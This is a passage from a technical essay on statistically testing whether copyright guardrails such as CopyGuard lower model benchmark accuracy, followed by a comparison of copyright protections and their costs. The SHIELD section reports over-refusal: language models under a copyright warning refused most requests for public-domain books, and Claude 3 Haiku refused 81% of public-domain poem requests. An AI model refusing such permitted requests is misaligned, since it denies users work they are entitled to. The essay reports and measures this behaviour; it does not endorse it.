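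Question-sampling noise matters again when generalising beyond this set of questions. Suppose the guardrail causes the model to miss three of these 900 questions every time. The loss on this set is then real, but another set of 900 might contain one such question, or six. A company that wants to predict how well the model will answer its customers' questions has to allow for this variation, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

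### Varying answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most likely next word, which in theory removes prediction noise. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they did this. Miller advises against it as a way of getting a more precise score, because it changes the behaviour being measured and can turn prediction noise into question-sampling noise, which averaging can't reduce. In his example of a true-or-false test, the variance between questions triples, because the model is now always right on questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on those it used to get right 40% of the time.

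A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this matters on a busy server, drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that word then affects the rest of the answer. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

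Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on 25,282 text questions, at temperature zero and on the same type of hardware, and 1.31% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only 0.02 points because gains and losses nearly balanced. Changing the software or the type of graphics processor (GPU), which in theory should make no difference, flipped up to 2.8% of the answers. At the 1.31% rate, 900 questions would produce about 12 flips. The standard error of the difference in scores would then be 0.38 points, so a shift of 0.3 points would be ordinary.

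*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, contains an accidental experiment that closely resembles the CopyGuard test. The researchers added a simulated user who gives feedback only after the agent's first attempt has failed. This user can't affect the first attempt, yet 113 of 980 first attempts (11.5%) changed outcome between the runs with and without it, all at temperature zero. Programming tasks involve much longer outputs than exam questions, so small differences have more room to grow. Still, someone comparing only the two sets of scores might have wrongly attributed these changes to the simulated user.

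Measurements on vision-language models show smaller but still relevant variation:

| Source | Test at fixed settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) | three runs at temperature zero | standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.42 points |
| *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) | 31 runs on 625 images at temperature zero | GPT-4o varied, with a 95% interval of ±0.19 points; three open models did not vary |
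| *VISTA* (2026) | three runs of one system on BabyVision, a test of visual skills | 61.5%, 61.5% and 66.7% |

The last row shows why two runs are not enough. After the second run, the score would have looked perfectly stable. In VANTAGE-Bench, by contrast, question-sampling noise was much larger than the variation between runs, at about ±2.7 points for visual question answering.

Other results suggest that the noise depends on the model and how it is run. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero, compared with 9% for a small Llama model. Many of those differences would be only in wording and would not change a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences to numerical precision, batch size and the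 type and number of GPUs. According to Kübler and colleagues, that work found accuracy shifts of up to 9% in models that reason at length before answering. Xu and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.7 that reasons this way.

The differences in the CopyGuard table are surprisingly small. The twelve MMMU differences have a typical size (root mean square) of 0.17 points, less than half of what a flip rate of 1.31% would produce. Claude 3.7's scores changed by no more than 0.2 points on any benchmark. This may be because short multiple-choice answers flip less often than the ones Kübler and colleagues tested, and because open models run on a team's own machines can be fully repeatable.

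Alternatively, Xu and colleagues may have generated each model's ordinary answers once and used them in both conditions. CopyGuard's design would allow this, since an unflagged question gets the bare model's answer anyway. Most of the differences would then come from flagged questions rather than prediction noise. They would still be too small to generalise from, just as three spoiled questions out of 900 would be.

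### Graders and answer extraction

A model's MM-Vet score can change even when its answers stay the same, because GPT-4 marks the answers and its marks can vary. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the same responses repeatedly, the total scores had a spread of 0.1 to 0.6 points. None of the twelve MM-Vet differences in the CopyGuard table exceeds 0.4 points, so variation in GPT-4's marking alone could plausibly account for all of them.

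Newer graders also give noisy scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, an AI judge scored the same records of two agents' work three times. The two agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points.

Different graders disagree by much more than 0.3 points. In *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025), three AI graders marked the same 300 answers from GPT-4o and accepted 57%, 59% and 68% of them, while human markers accepted 64%. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that ordinary error bars leave out variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. This omission gets worse as a test gets larger, because the error bar shrinks but the grader doesn't improve.

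A grader's constant bias matters less in a before-and-after test. If GPT-4 marks every answer too high by the same amount, it inflates both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Only the random variation in its marking adds noise, and this may be fairly small compared with the variation in the tested model's own answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that most of the noise in his tests came from the model being tested rather than the AI judge, though his questions were about safety, not charts or exam problems.

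Programs that extract answers can cause larger errors. In an extreme case from *Learning to Look*, a model scored 8.9% on MMMU with the default extraction rule because the program couldn't parse most of its long responses. The same saved responses scored 55.1% with a better rule. These failures would have little effect on a comparison if they were equally common with and without the guardrail, but a reminder that lengthens the answers would make them more common with it.

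MMMU's rule of guessing when a response contains no answer also adds randomness. Some papers, such as *ESC* (2026), keep this rule, while others count such responses as wrong. Suppose 20 of the 900 responses contain no answer and each guess has a 22% chance of being right. Two independent rounds of guessing on the same responses would typically differ by about 0.3 points. Fixing the random numbers in advance prevents this, as long as the same responses lack an answer both times.

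### A possible pattern on MMBench

A pattern across the table could be informative even if no single difference is, for example if twelve models all lost a little on the same benchmark.

The table shows no overall safety tax. Scores fell 19 times and rose 17 times, and the average change was −0.01 points. The sign test, which uses the same coin-toss reasoning as McNemar's test but counts models instead of questions, gives a p-value of 0.87 for this split.

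| Benchmark | Rises | Falls | Ties | Average change | Sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 4 | 5 | 3 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| MMBench | 1 | 9 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| MathVista | 6 | 2 | 4 | +0.08 | 0.29 |
| MM-Vet | 6 | 3 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.51 |

MMBench's nine-to-one split is unusual, since ten fair coin flips would be at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. But with four benchmarks, the chance that at least one looks unusual is greater than the chance for any particular one. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and cautious remedy, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which raises it to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *The Cost of Language* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested a change to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six visual tasks. The combined result had a p-value of 0.025, but no single task remained significant after the correction.

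Even 0.09 is probably too low, because the sign test treats the models as independent. They all answered the same questions, and in Wang's data, models of similar overall accuracy tend to get the same ones right and wrong. CopyGuard also uses the same text recognition and copyright search for every model, so if it flags a poster as protected in one model's test, it will probably flag it in the others. If three flagged posters make nine models miss the same three questions, the nine drops in score are closer to one independent observation than to nine.

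The sizes of the drops would fit this explanation, since six of the nine are exactly 0.2 points, or about two to four questions depending on the test set. But with so few possible values between 0 and −0.3, some repetition is expected.

The hint of harm is still worth taking seriously because MMBench includes questions about reading text, which are the most likely to cause a false alarm, and its strict scoring makes small losses easier to see. If CopyGuard does any harm on these four benchmarks, we would expect to see it on MMBench.

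If CopyGuard caused the drop in scores, several models should have started getting the same flagged questions wrong once it was added. Prediction noise would have caused errors across questions that CopyGuard did not affect.

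## How to test whether a guardrail changes accuracy

A company testing its own guardrail can check for such a pattern if it saves the individual answers and logs the flagged questions. It also needs a way to tell harm from noise, and a study of a different problem is a good example to follow.

### A model case: faster inference

Companies use shortcuts to make language models cheaper to run, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or skipping some of the model's layers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, measured whether such shortcuts make the answers worse. Testing a guardrail is a similar problem, because in both cases someone changes a system and hopes that its quality stays the same. Kaplan names safety filtering as another use of the method.

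Kaplan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, 220 prompts, including requests for explanations in English and Chinese, short programming tasks and hard maths problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7, with the version of the model that wrote it hidden. The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and for each prompt Kaplan compared each shortcut's rating with the average rating of those two answers.

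Two answers from the same model also allow a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. One answer may be better than the other by chance, but over many prompts the two sets should score about the same. If they don't, something is wrong with the judge or the analysis. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The interval includes zero, so the test passed.

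Kaplan added a null test for the software. The test uses speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts a few words and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output provably follows the same probabilities as the full model's own output, apart from rounding. A difference in quality would therefore suggest a bug. During development, the test exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

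A broken test that always gave zero would pass both null tests, so Kaplan included two positive controls, which are versions of the model with known damage. Both used only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers to generate text. They lost 1.07 and 1.67 points, compared with 0.59 and 1.05 in earlier work. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although Kaplan had predicted much smaller ones. He attributes the larger losses to a different decoding setting and the addition of harder problems.

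Before the run, he also set 0.3 rating points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. He counted a shortcut as equivalent to the full model only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3.

| Version of the model | Difference in rating | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer from the unmodified model (null test) | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.08 | equivalent |
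| Speculative decoding, strict rule (null test) | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | equivalent |
| Speculative decoding, lenient rule | −0.02 | −0.14 to +0.10 | equivalent |
| 4-bit weights | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.12 | equivalent |
| 3-bit weights | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | worse |
| 15 layers, with periodic correction (positive control) | −1.07 | −1.26 to −0.87 | worse |
| 15 layers, without correction (positive control) | −1.67 | −1.90 to −1.43 | worse |

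The averages don't show how much the effect differs between types of prompt. The 3-bit weights lowered scores by 0.09 points on arithmetic word problems but by 1.11 on the hard problems. A copyright guardrail would probably be just as uneven, with no effect on geometry questions and most of the lost accuracy on questions about printed text.

Kaplan also checked 27 maths problems against computed answers. The unmodified model solved 19 on the first run and 15 on the second. A company that ran the model once before installing a guardrail and once after could mistake a four-problem drop like this for an effect of the guardrail.

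### Count the triggers

A guardrail test can begin with something simpler than Kaplan's. If the guardrail triggers on *k* of *n* questions and the rest keep their original answers, the score can't change by more than the trigger rate, *k*/*n*. The saved answers make this bound tighter. If the bare model got *c* of the *k* triggered questions right, the guardrail can lose at most *c* correct answers and gain at most *k* − *c*:

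−*c* / *n* ≤ change in accuracy ≤ (*k* − *c*) / *n*

If a copyright check triggers on three of MMMU's 900 validation questions, and the model without the guardrail had answered two of those correctly, the guardrail can lower the score by at most 0.22 points or raise it by at most 0.11. If a full rerun showed a net loss of three questions, about the size of GPT-4o-mini's drop, noise must have caused at least one of the losses.

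The bound also holds for MM-Vet's partial marks, since no question is worth more than one mark, but with only 218 questions, a single trigger can move the score by 0.46 points. Under Liu and colleagues' rule for MMBench, one wrong pass fails the whole question, so a question counts as triggered if the guardrail triggers on any pass. If a check flagged 1% of passes independently, it would affect almost 4% of the four-option questions.

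A © mark in the watermark on a stock photo, the credit line under a map or the small print on a poster could set off CopyGuard's content check. Its web search might also identify text without a copyright notice, since many MMMU questions come from textbooks. The request check is most likely to raise false alarms on questions that ask the model to read out, transcribe or translate something, such as "What is written on the sign?"

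A tester can do much of this counting without running the vision-language model, because text recognition, the phrase search and the copyright lookup need only the images. A trigger also requires a risky request, so the number of images these checks mark as protected is an upper limit on *k*. This limit is the same for all twelve models. If it is small enough, the company can answer its question without running any benchmarks. The exact count for CopyGuard also requires the guarded model to judge the text of each request.

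The bound of *k*/*n* applies to these *n* questions, but customers will ask different ones. Three triggers in 900 questions are compatible with a true trigger rate of up to 0.86% (the one-sided 95% limit from the binomial distribution). Even at that rate, the guardrail couldn't lower accuracy by a full percentage point on similar questions. With no triggers in 900, the limit would be 0.33%.

The same calculation shows how much to make of CopyGuard's clean record on harmless requests. Xu and colleagues saw no refusals in 80 interactions per set and concluded that false positives are rare. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 80 independent requests is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

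*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

A guardrail that wrongly refused 3.7% of these requests, or about one in 27, would therefore still have a 5% chance of showing no refusals in the test. The test rules out only higher rates at the 95% level. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 requests without a refusal, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Those numbers are valid only if the requests are independent. A tester learns much less from ten wordings of one request about the same page than from ten requests about different pages. A lack of refusals also doesn't mean the guardrail never triggered, because a needless reminder can make an answer worse without causing a refusal.

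### Reuse saved answers or repeat both conditions

With a guardrail like CopyGuard, the tester can save the answers that the model gives to all the questions without the guardrail, then generate new answers only for the questions the guardrail flags. The two sets of answers can then differ only on questions where the guardrail acted.

Testers have to save the scores along with the answers. Otherwise GPT-4 might score an unchanged MM-Vet answer differently the second time, or MMMU's scoring program might randomly pick a different option for a response that contains no answer. On MMBench, testers usually stop asking a question once the model has failed one pass. They should run every pass on the flagged questions, because a reminder could lead the model to answer the failed pass correctly, and they would then need its answers from the other passes.

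This approach saves a lot of computation, and the tester can use some of it to repeat the flagged questions. For example, asking three questions twenty times each with the guardrail and twenty times each without it takes only 120 answers. That is enough to show a large effect, such as a fall from 80% correct to 40% on one question. With a single answer per condition, the tester could easily miss such an effect or mistake a random change in the answer for one.

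Reusing answers doesn't work for safety training or a fixed reminder, since these can change any answer. Reusing answers also misses faults in the surrounding software, which might shrink images, cut off long prompts or time out. To cover these cases, the tester has to run every question in both conditions and include a null test.

The simplest null test is to run the bare model twice, as Kaplan did. If 12 answers flip between the two bare runs and 13 flip between a bare run and the guarded one, the tester has little reason to suspect the guardrail. A null test for the software needs a setting that provably changes nothing. Kaplan gives the example of setting a watermark's strength to zero. For a guardrail, the tester could leave all the checks running but ignore their results, so that the user always gets the bare model's answer. If scores still fall by more than they vary between bare runs,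 the software is probably causing the drop.

The tester can also easily build a positive control by making the guardrail block 45 of the 900 questions at random. If the bare model answered 27 of those correctly and blocked questions count as wrong, the score should fall by 3 points, apart from noise in the other answers. If it falls by only about 1.9 points, the scoring program is probably guessing an option for each blocked question, as MMMU's does.

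Blocking different shares of the questions, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, would show how small a loss the test can detect. Kaplan varied the amount of damage in this way in a follow-up study of unwanted changes in models' behaviour, training models on medical advice and varying the share that was harmful from none to all.

### Decide in advance how to score refusals

A blocked question has no answer to mark, so the tester needs a rule for scoring it. Suppose a model without the guardrail gets 540 of 900 questions right. The guardrail then blocks 27 questions, including 18 the model had answered correctly, and the other answers stay the same.

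| Rule for a blocked question | Guarded score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 522 of 900, or 58.0% | −2.0 |
| Give a quarter of a mark, as for a random guess | 528.75 of 900, or 58.75% | −1.25 |
| Leave it out of the guarded score | 522 of 873, or 59.8% | −0.2 |

Leaving the blocked questions out of both scores would eliminate the loss. A tester who sees the results before choosing how to score blocked questions can therefore reach almost any conclusion. People have disagreed over this choice when scoring Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

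A lenient rule can be justified. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which tests whether language models can answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, gives invalid answers 0.25 marks because its odd prompts may have confused the models. It also reports results with invalid answers marked wrong, and its conclusions hold under both rules.

The strict rule makes more sense as the main one for a company with paying customers, because a customer whose question is blocked gets nothing useful. Counting refusals separately then shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from them.

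The program that extracts answers also needs a fixed rule. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that changing the extraction rule raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. *Learning to Look* applies the same sequence of rules to every model's saved responses. Its program searches for the last explicit statement of an answer, then for an option letter in bold, and so on. If every rule fails, it counts the response as wrong. This approach would also suit a guardrail test, because a reminder may change how the model phrases its answers.

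### Test for equivalence

The usual next step is to test whether the two scores differ significantly. A non-significant result can mean either that there is no real difference or that the test was too small to detect one, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains. Even if a guardrail turned all five correct answers on a five-question benchmark into wrong ones, the difference would not be significant, because five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625.

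A company that wants to show that its guardrail does no harm needs an equivalence test. Such a test can show that the difference in accuracy is smaller than a margin *m* chosen beforehand, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of one test is that the guardrail lowers accuracy by at least *m* points, and that of the other is that it raises accuracy by at least *m* points. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, the scores count as equivalent within ±*m*.

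This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval.

Here are two of the earlier examples of a net loss of three questions out of 900, now with a margin of one point.

| Losses and gains | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within one point? |
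|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | −0.33 | −0.99 to +0.33 | yes, but only just |
| 23 and 20 | −0.33 | −1.53 to +0.87 | undecided |

Neither difference is significant, and the scores are the same in both cases. But in the second case the guardrail could be lowering accuracy by a point and a half, and the company would need more data to rule that out.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. When Kaplan repeated his study on Llama-3.1-8B, the null test for the software gave −0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval was inside his margin of 0.3 points but excluded zero, and he could not establish the cause. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. The largest was 4.8 points, well within its margin of 10. A loss of 4.8 points would be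 serious for a guardrail, so a verdict of "equivalent" means little unless the margin is reported with it.

The margin should depend on the decision the test will inform. If the company would install the guardrail if accuracy fell by half a point but reconsider at a full point, one point is a sensible margin. The tester has to fix the margin in advance, or they could widen it until the guardrail passes. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fixed its margin before computing any paired test. It also reports the smallest margin at which each pair of systems would have passed, which helps readers with stricter standards. In the table above, the smallest passing margin is 0.99 points for the first case and 1.53 for the second.

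### How many questions the test needs

Lakens gives a formula for the sample size. For paired answers that are either right or wrong, it becomes

*n* = (*z*(α) + *z*(β/2))² × *f* / *m*²

where *f* is the share of questions that flip. It takes the place of the variance, because with no net change the variance of the differences on single questions is simply the flip rate. At the 5% level, *z*(α) is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence if there is no true difference, the remaining 20% is split between the two ends of the interval, and *z*(β/2) is 1.282.

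With a margin of one point and 2% of answers flipping, this gives

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,700

If 10% flip, the number rises to about 8,600. Halving the margin makes it four times as large.

| Flip rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 860 | 3,400 | 9,500 |
| 2% | 1,700 | 6,900 | 19,000 |
| 10% | 8,600 | 34,000 | 95,000 |

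Singh uses 0.84 where Lakens's formula has 1.28, which gives question counts about 28% lower. With no true difference, the two one-sided tests would then both succeed about 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%. The lower count is correct for a company that only wants to rule out a loss, because it can drop the test for a gain. At a flip rate of 2%, about 1,240 questions are enough for that company.

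The figures in the table hold only if the guardrail has no effect on average. If it lowers accuracy by half a point, the test must distinguish a half-point loss from a full-point loss, which takes about 4,900 questions at a 2% flip rate. The number of questions needed grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

The flip rate has to be measured because a benchmark's difficulty doesn't predict it well. When Singh compared compressed models with their originals, 14% of answers typically flipped on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. For a guardrail, the null test, which compares two runs without the guardrail, gives a reasonable first estimate.

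MMMU's 900 validation questions are enough for a one-point margin only if about 1% of answers or fewer flip. MM-Vet's 218 questions are far too few at any of these flip rates. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested for equivalence within two points on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test, but not on the 77 questions of an official test, because that sample was too small.

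A tester with too few questions can pool the smaller sets of MMMU, MMBench and MathVista. This gives about 3,190 questions, enough for a one-point margin at a 2% flip rate, though a pooled score can hide harm to one type of question. The tester can also average repeated runs. Wang's analysis implies that if all the flips come from prediction noise, averaging ten runs in each condition cuts the variance to a tenth, so about 900 questions would be enough at a 10% flip rate. For a guardrail that leaves most answers alone, reusing saved answers takes the least work, because only triggered questions can flip. With three triggers in 900 questions, the trigger bound limits the effect on this set to less than one point, so no equivalence test is needed.

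Some questions share an image, so a single © mark could cause the guardrail to flag all of them. Miller recommends treating each such group of questions as one unit when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error about three times as large.

### What to report

Developers rarely publish enough for others to check a claim that a modified model performs as well as the original. Singh audited 16 such claims about compressed models. None stated a margin fixed in advance or came with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks. Singh also collected 1,707 before-and-after comparisons from public records. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145, some answers had changed between right and wrong. The 12 ties in the CopyGuard table are therefore weak evidence that the answers stayed the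 same.

Singh proposes that anyone making such a claim report a margin, the result of a paired equivalence test, the number of flips, and both the actual and required sample sizes. Singh also proposes that developers release the individual results. Reports on a guardrail need a few more items, because a guardrail can be a nuisance without affecting accuracy.

Xu and colleagues expect the guardrail to add no delay for harmless requests, but on a multiple-choice question the model may write only a single letter, so a slow web search could keep the user waiting.

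Harmless requests that involve copyright notices also need their own test. Suppose a customer uploads an invoice with "All Rights Reserved" in the footer and asks for a transcription. CopyGuard's content check will detect the notice, and its request check may well flag the request as an attempt to copy, even though the customer has the right to copy the text.

A short report on a guardrail test would include:

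- the exact question sets, the decoding settings, and whether the guardrail warns or blocks
- the number of triggers for each model and benchmark, with a list of the flagged questions
- losses and gains as separate figures, both overall and for questions that involve reading text
- the results of the null test and the positive control
- the rule for scoring refusals and unreadable answers, and how many of each occurred with and without the guardrail
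- the margin, the 90% interval, and the number of questions used and required
- the saved answers and marks for every question
- the typical and the longest waiting times, separately for flagged and unflagged requests
- the added cost per thousand requests, including extra model calls and web searches
- the number of refusals on harmless requests close to the filter's subject, with the upper limit on the true rate

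## Other ways of preventing copying, and what they cost

Developers have tried to prevent copying by instructing the model in each prompt, blocking words as the model writes them, and retraining the model to forget a work. Most of these methods are for models that read only text. Researchers have measured how several of them affect a model's score, and the losses range from nothing measurable to more than half.

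### SHIELD: a check on the request

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the defence most similar to CopyGuard, but for text models. Suppose a user pastes in the opening of a Harry Potter novel and lets the model continue it. A detector searches the prompt for word sequences, titles and authors that match a database of protected works. If it finds a match, a second component checks whether the work is in the public domain, first using Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and then Perplexity AI, a search service built on a language model.

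If the work is protected, SHIELD adds a warning and five worked examples to the prompt. Two of the examples show refusals to reproduce text, and three show answers to ordinary questions, such as who Harry's best friend is. If the detector finds nothing, or the work is in the public domain, the model gets the original prompt.

SHIELD raised refusal rates on 50 copyrighted bestsellers from 49% to 100% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 95% for Llama 3. In a test for side effects, five commercial models were asked to recite or continue 100 public-domain books and 100 public-domain poems. The results were identical with and without SHIELD. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the poem requests either way, so SHIELD neither caused nor reduced this over-refusal.

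This test was easy to pass because the team built the detector's database from the copyrighted texts in its own dataset, which gave the public-domain works almost nothing to match. A database of all books in print would include modern novels that quote old poems, so the detector could mistake those poems for copyrighted text.

Another experiment shows the effect of false alarms. The team added the warning and examples to every request for a public-domain book, whatever the detector found. Llama 2 refused 64% of these requests, Llama 3 refused 96% and Mistral refused all of them, although none of the three normally refused more than 4%. The warning evidently led the models to treat public-domain books as copyrighted. The number of extra refusals SHIELD causes for such books therefore depends almost entirely on how often it triggers by mistake. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured copying, refusals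 and speed, but not performance on ordinary tasks such as exam questions.

### Prompts, filters and unlearning compared

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared eight protections on the same texts. In its hypothetical scenario, a publisher asks a company to stop its model from reproducing certain articles. The model should still be able to report the facts in those articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

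The simplest protection was a system prompt, a fixed instruction telling the model not to violate copyright. Three others act while the model writes:

- MemFree checks whether the next word would complete a sequence from a blocked text. If so, it takes the next most likely word instead.
- R-CAD finds the blocked passage closest to the request and makes the words that this passage suggests less likely.
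- Top-k perturbation adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest words, without using a list of blocked texts.

The remaining four were forms of unlearning, further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on a text. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign the blocked text a lower probability. Gradient difference does the same but also trains on permitted text, to preserve the model's other abilities. KL minimisation instead keeps the model's predictions on permitted text close to those of the original model. Preference optimisation trains the model to refuse rather than give the blocked answer.

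To test all eight, the team first trained Llama 2 7B on news articles so that it memorised them. They then measured general ability with MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an AI judge marks out of 10. They also asked the model about facts in the blocked articles and in other news articles, and scored its answers by their word overlap with a reference answer.

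The win rate in the table is the chance that a method copies less than another randomly chosen method on a given example and similarity measure.

| Method | Win rate against copying (%) | MMLU | MT-Bench | Facts in blocked articles | Facts in other articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
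| Top-k perturbation | 28.9 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.00 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 1.00 |

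Most of the MMLU scores have a confidence interval of about ±3 points, so the system prompt's loss of 1.3 points could easily be noise. The loss of nearly 20 points from gradient difference is too large to be noise. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so a model that scores 15.8% has probably stopped giving readable answers to many of them.

Preference optimisation lowered the MMLU score by only 2.2 points but halved the MT-Bench score. A model can apparently still choose correct answers after losing much of its ability to write a useful reply. Similar damage could go undetected on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMMU and MMBench.

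R-CAD reduces speed but seems to have no other drawback, because it switches off when it finds no blocked passage close enough to the request. When the team made it retrieve the right article for every question, the score for facts in blocked articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7. The unchanged scores in the table therefore show how rarely R-CAD triggered, and are little guide to how much it lowers scores when it does.

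MemFree left the MMLU score unchanged but introduced errors into some harmless answers. In one MT-Bench conversation, the model correctly added $8,000 and $4,000, but MemFree changed the total from "$12,000" to "$12,00", presumably because the full figure would have completed a blocked sequence. The AI judge lowered the score only from 10 to 9. A scoring program that compares final numbers with an answer key, such as MathVista's, would have marked the total wrong.

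The filter also didn't prevent copying very well. The model's output often got past it because of misspellings or missing spaces, and otherwise stayed close to the article. In one case, the 2008 hurricane season became the "200" season, which added an error but left the text almost as close to the original.

These are old results on a weak model. Training Llama 2 to memorise the articles had already lowered its MMLU score from 48.2 to 35.3, a larger drop than five of the eight protections then caused. The ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the exact numbers.

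### Newer methods for text models

Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) repeated part of this comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B and added their own method, SCOPE. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. SCOPE picks the 1,000 features that respond most strongly to copyrighted text relative to general text, and sets any of them to zero when it rises above a threshold.

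| Method | MMLU, Gemma 2 (change in points) | MMLU, Llama 3 (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| SCOPE | 66.7 (−0.6) | 63.1 (−0.4) |
| System prompt | 67.0 (−0.3) | 63.2 (−0.3) |
| R-CAD | 66.3 (−1.0) | 62.4 (−1.1) |
| MemFree | 66.1 (−1.2) | 62.8 (−0.7) |
| Top-k perturbation | 46.1 (−21.2) | 45.8 (−17.7) |

SCOPE had the highest average win rate against copying on both models. Zhang and colleagues write that it leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged, but their table shows losses of 0.6 and 0.4 points.

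Losses this small can be real on a test as large as MMLU. The full test has about 14,000 questions, so 0.6 points is about 84 questions. If the team used the full test, that net loss would be statistically significant unless more than about 13% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The paper gives neither the number of changed answers nor error bars for these scores, so it is unclear whether the loss is real.

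MMLU may also fail to detect SCOPE's side effects. SCOPE suppresses features that correspond to things like dialogue between characters and turns in a plot. Suppressing them might make a model worse at writing original stories, which a multiple-choice exam would not reveal.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use two models at once. The "risky" one is large and has read copyrighted books, while the "safe" one is small and has read only public-domain and openly licensed text. For each next word, the method mixes their probabilities:

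*p*(word) ∝ *p*(safe)^(λ/(1+λ)) × *p*(risky)^(1/(1+λ))

When λ is 0, the combined probabilities are the risky model's, and as λ grows, they approach the safe model's. Suppose the risky model gives the next word of a memorised novel a probability of 0.9 and another word 0.05, while the safe model gives them 0.01 and 0.2. With λ equal to 1, the weights are √(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095 for the memorised word and √(0.05 × 0.2) = 0.1 for the other, so the memorised word is slightly less likely.

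The operator sets a budget for how far the mixture may depart from the safe model over the whole answer, and the method uses the smallest λ that stays within it. Words the models agree on use little of the budget, and what is left carries over to later words. If the prompt looks memorised, the method starts with a smaller budget, because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

The same arithmetic could suppress a correct answer. If only the large model has learned a compound's boiling point, only that model will give the right number a high probability, just as with a memorised word. The main comparison in He et al. doesn't use exam questions, but it includes a test of facts in which the models write short biographies and a program checks each claim.

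He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. With Anchored Decoding, 53% of claims were correct, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. Fluency was 4.02 out of 5 with Anchored Decoding and 3.18 with MemFree. The system prompt never reached 75%. The table has no figures for the unprotected model, though He and colleagues describe their method's fluency and factuality as near the original level. Running the second model made Anchored Decoding about 1.1 times slower.

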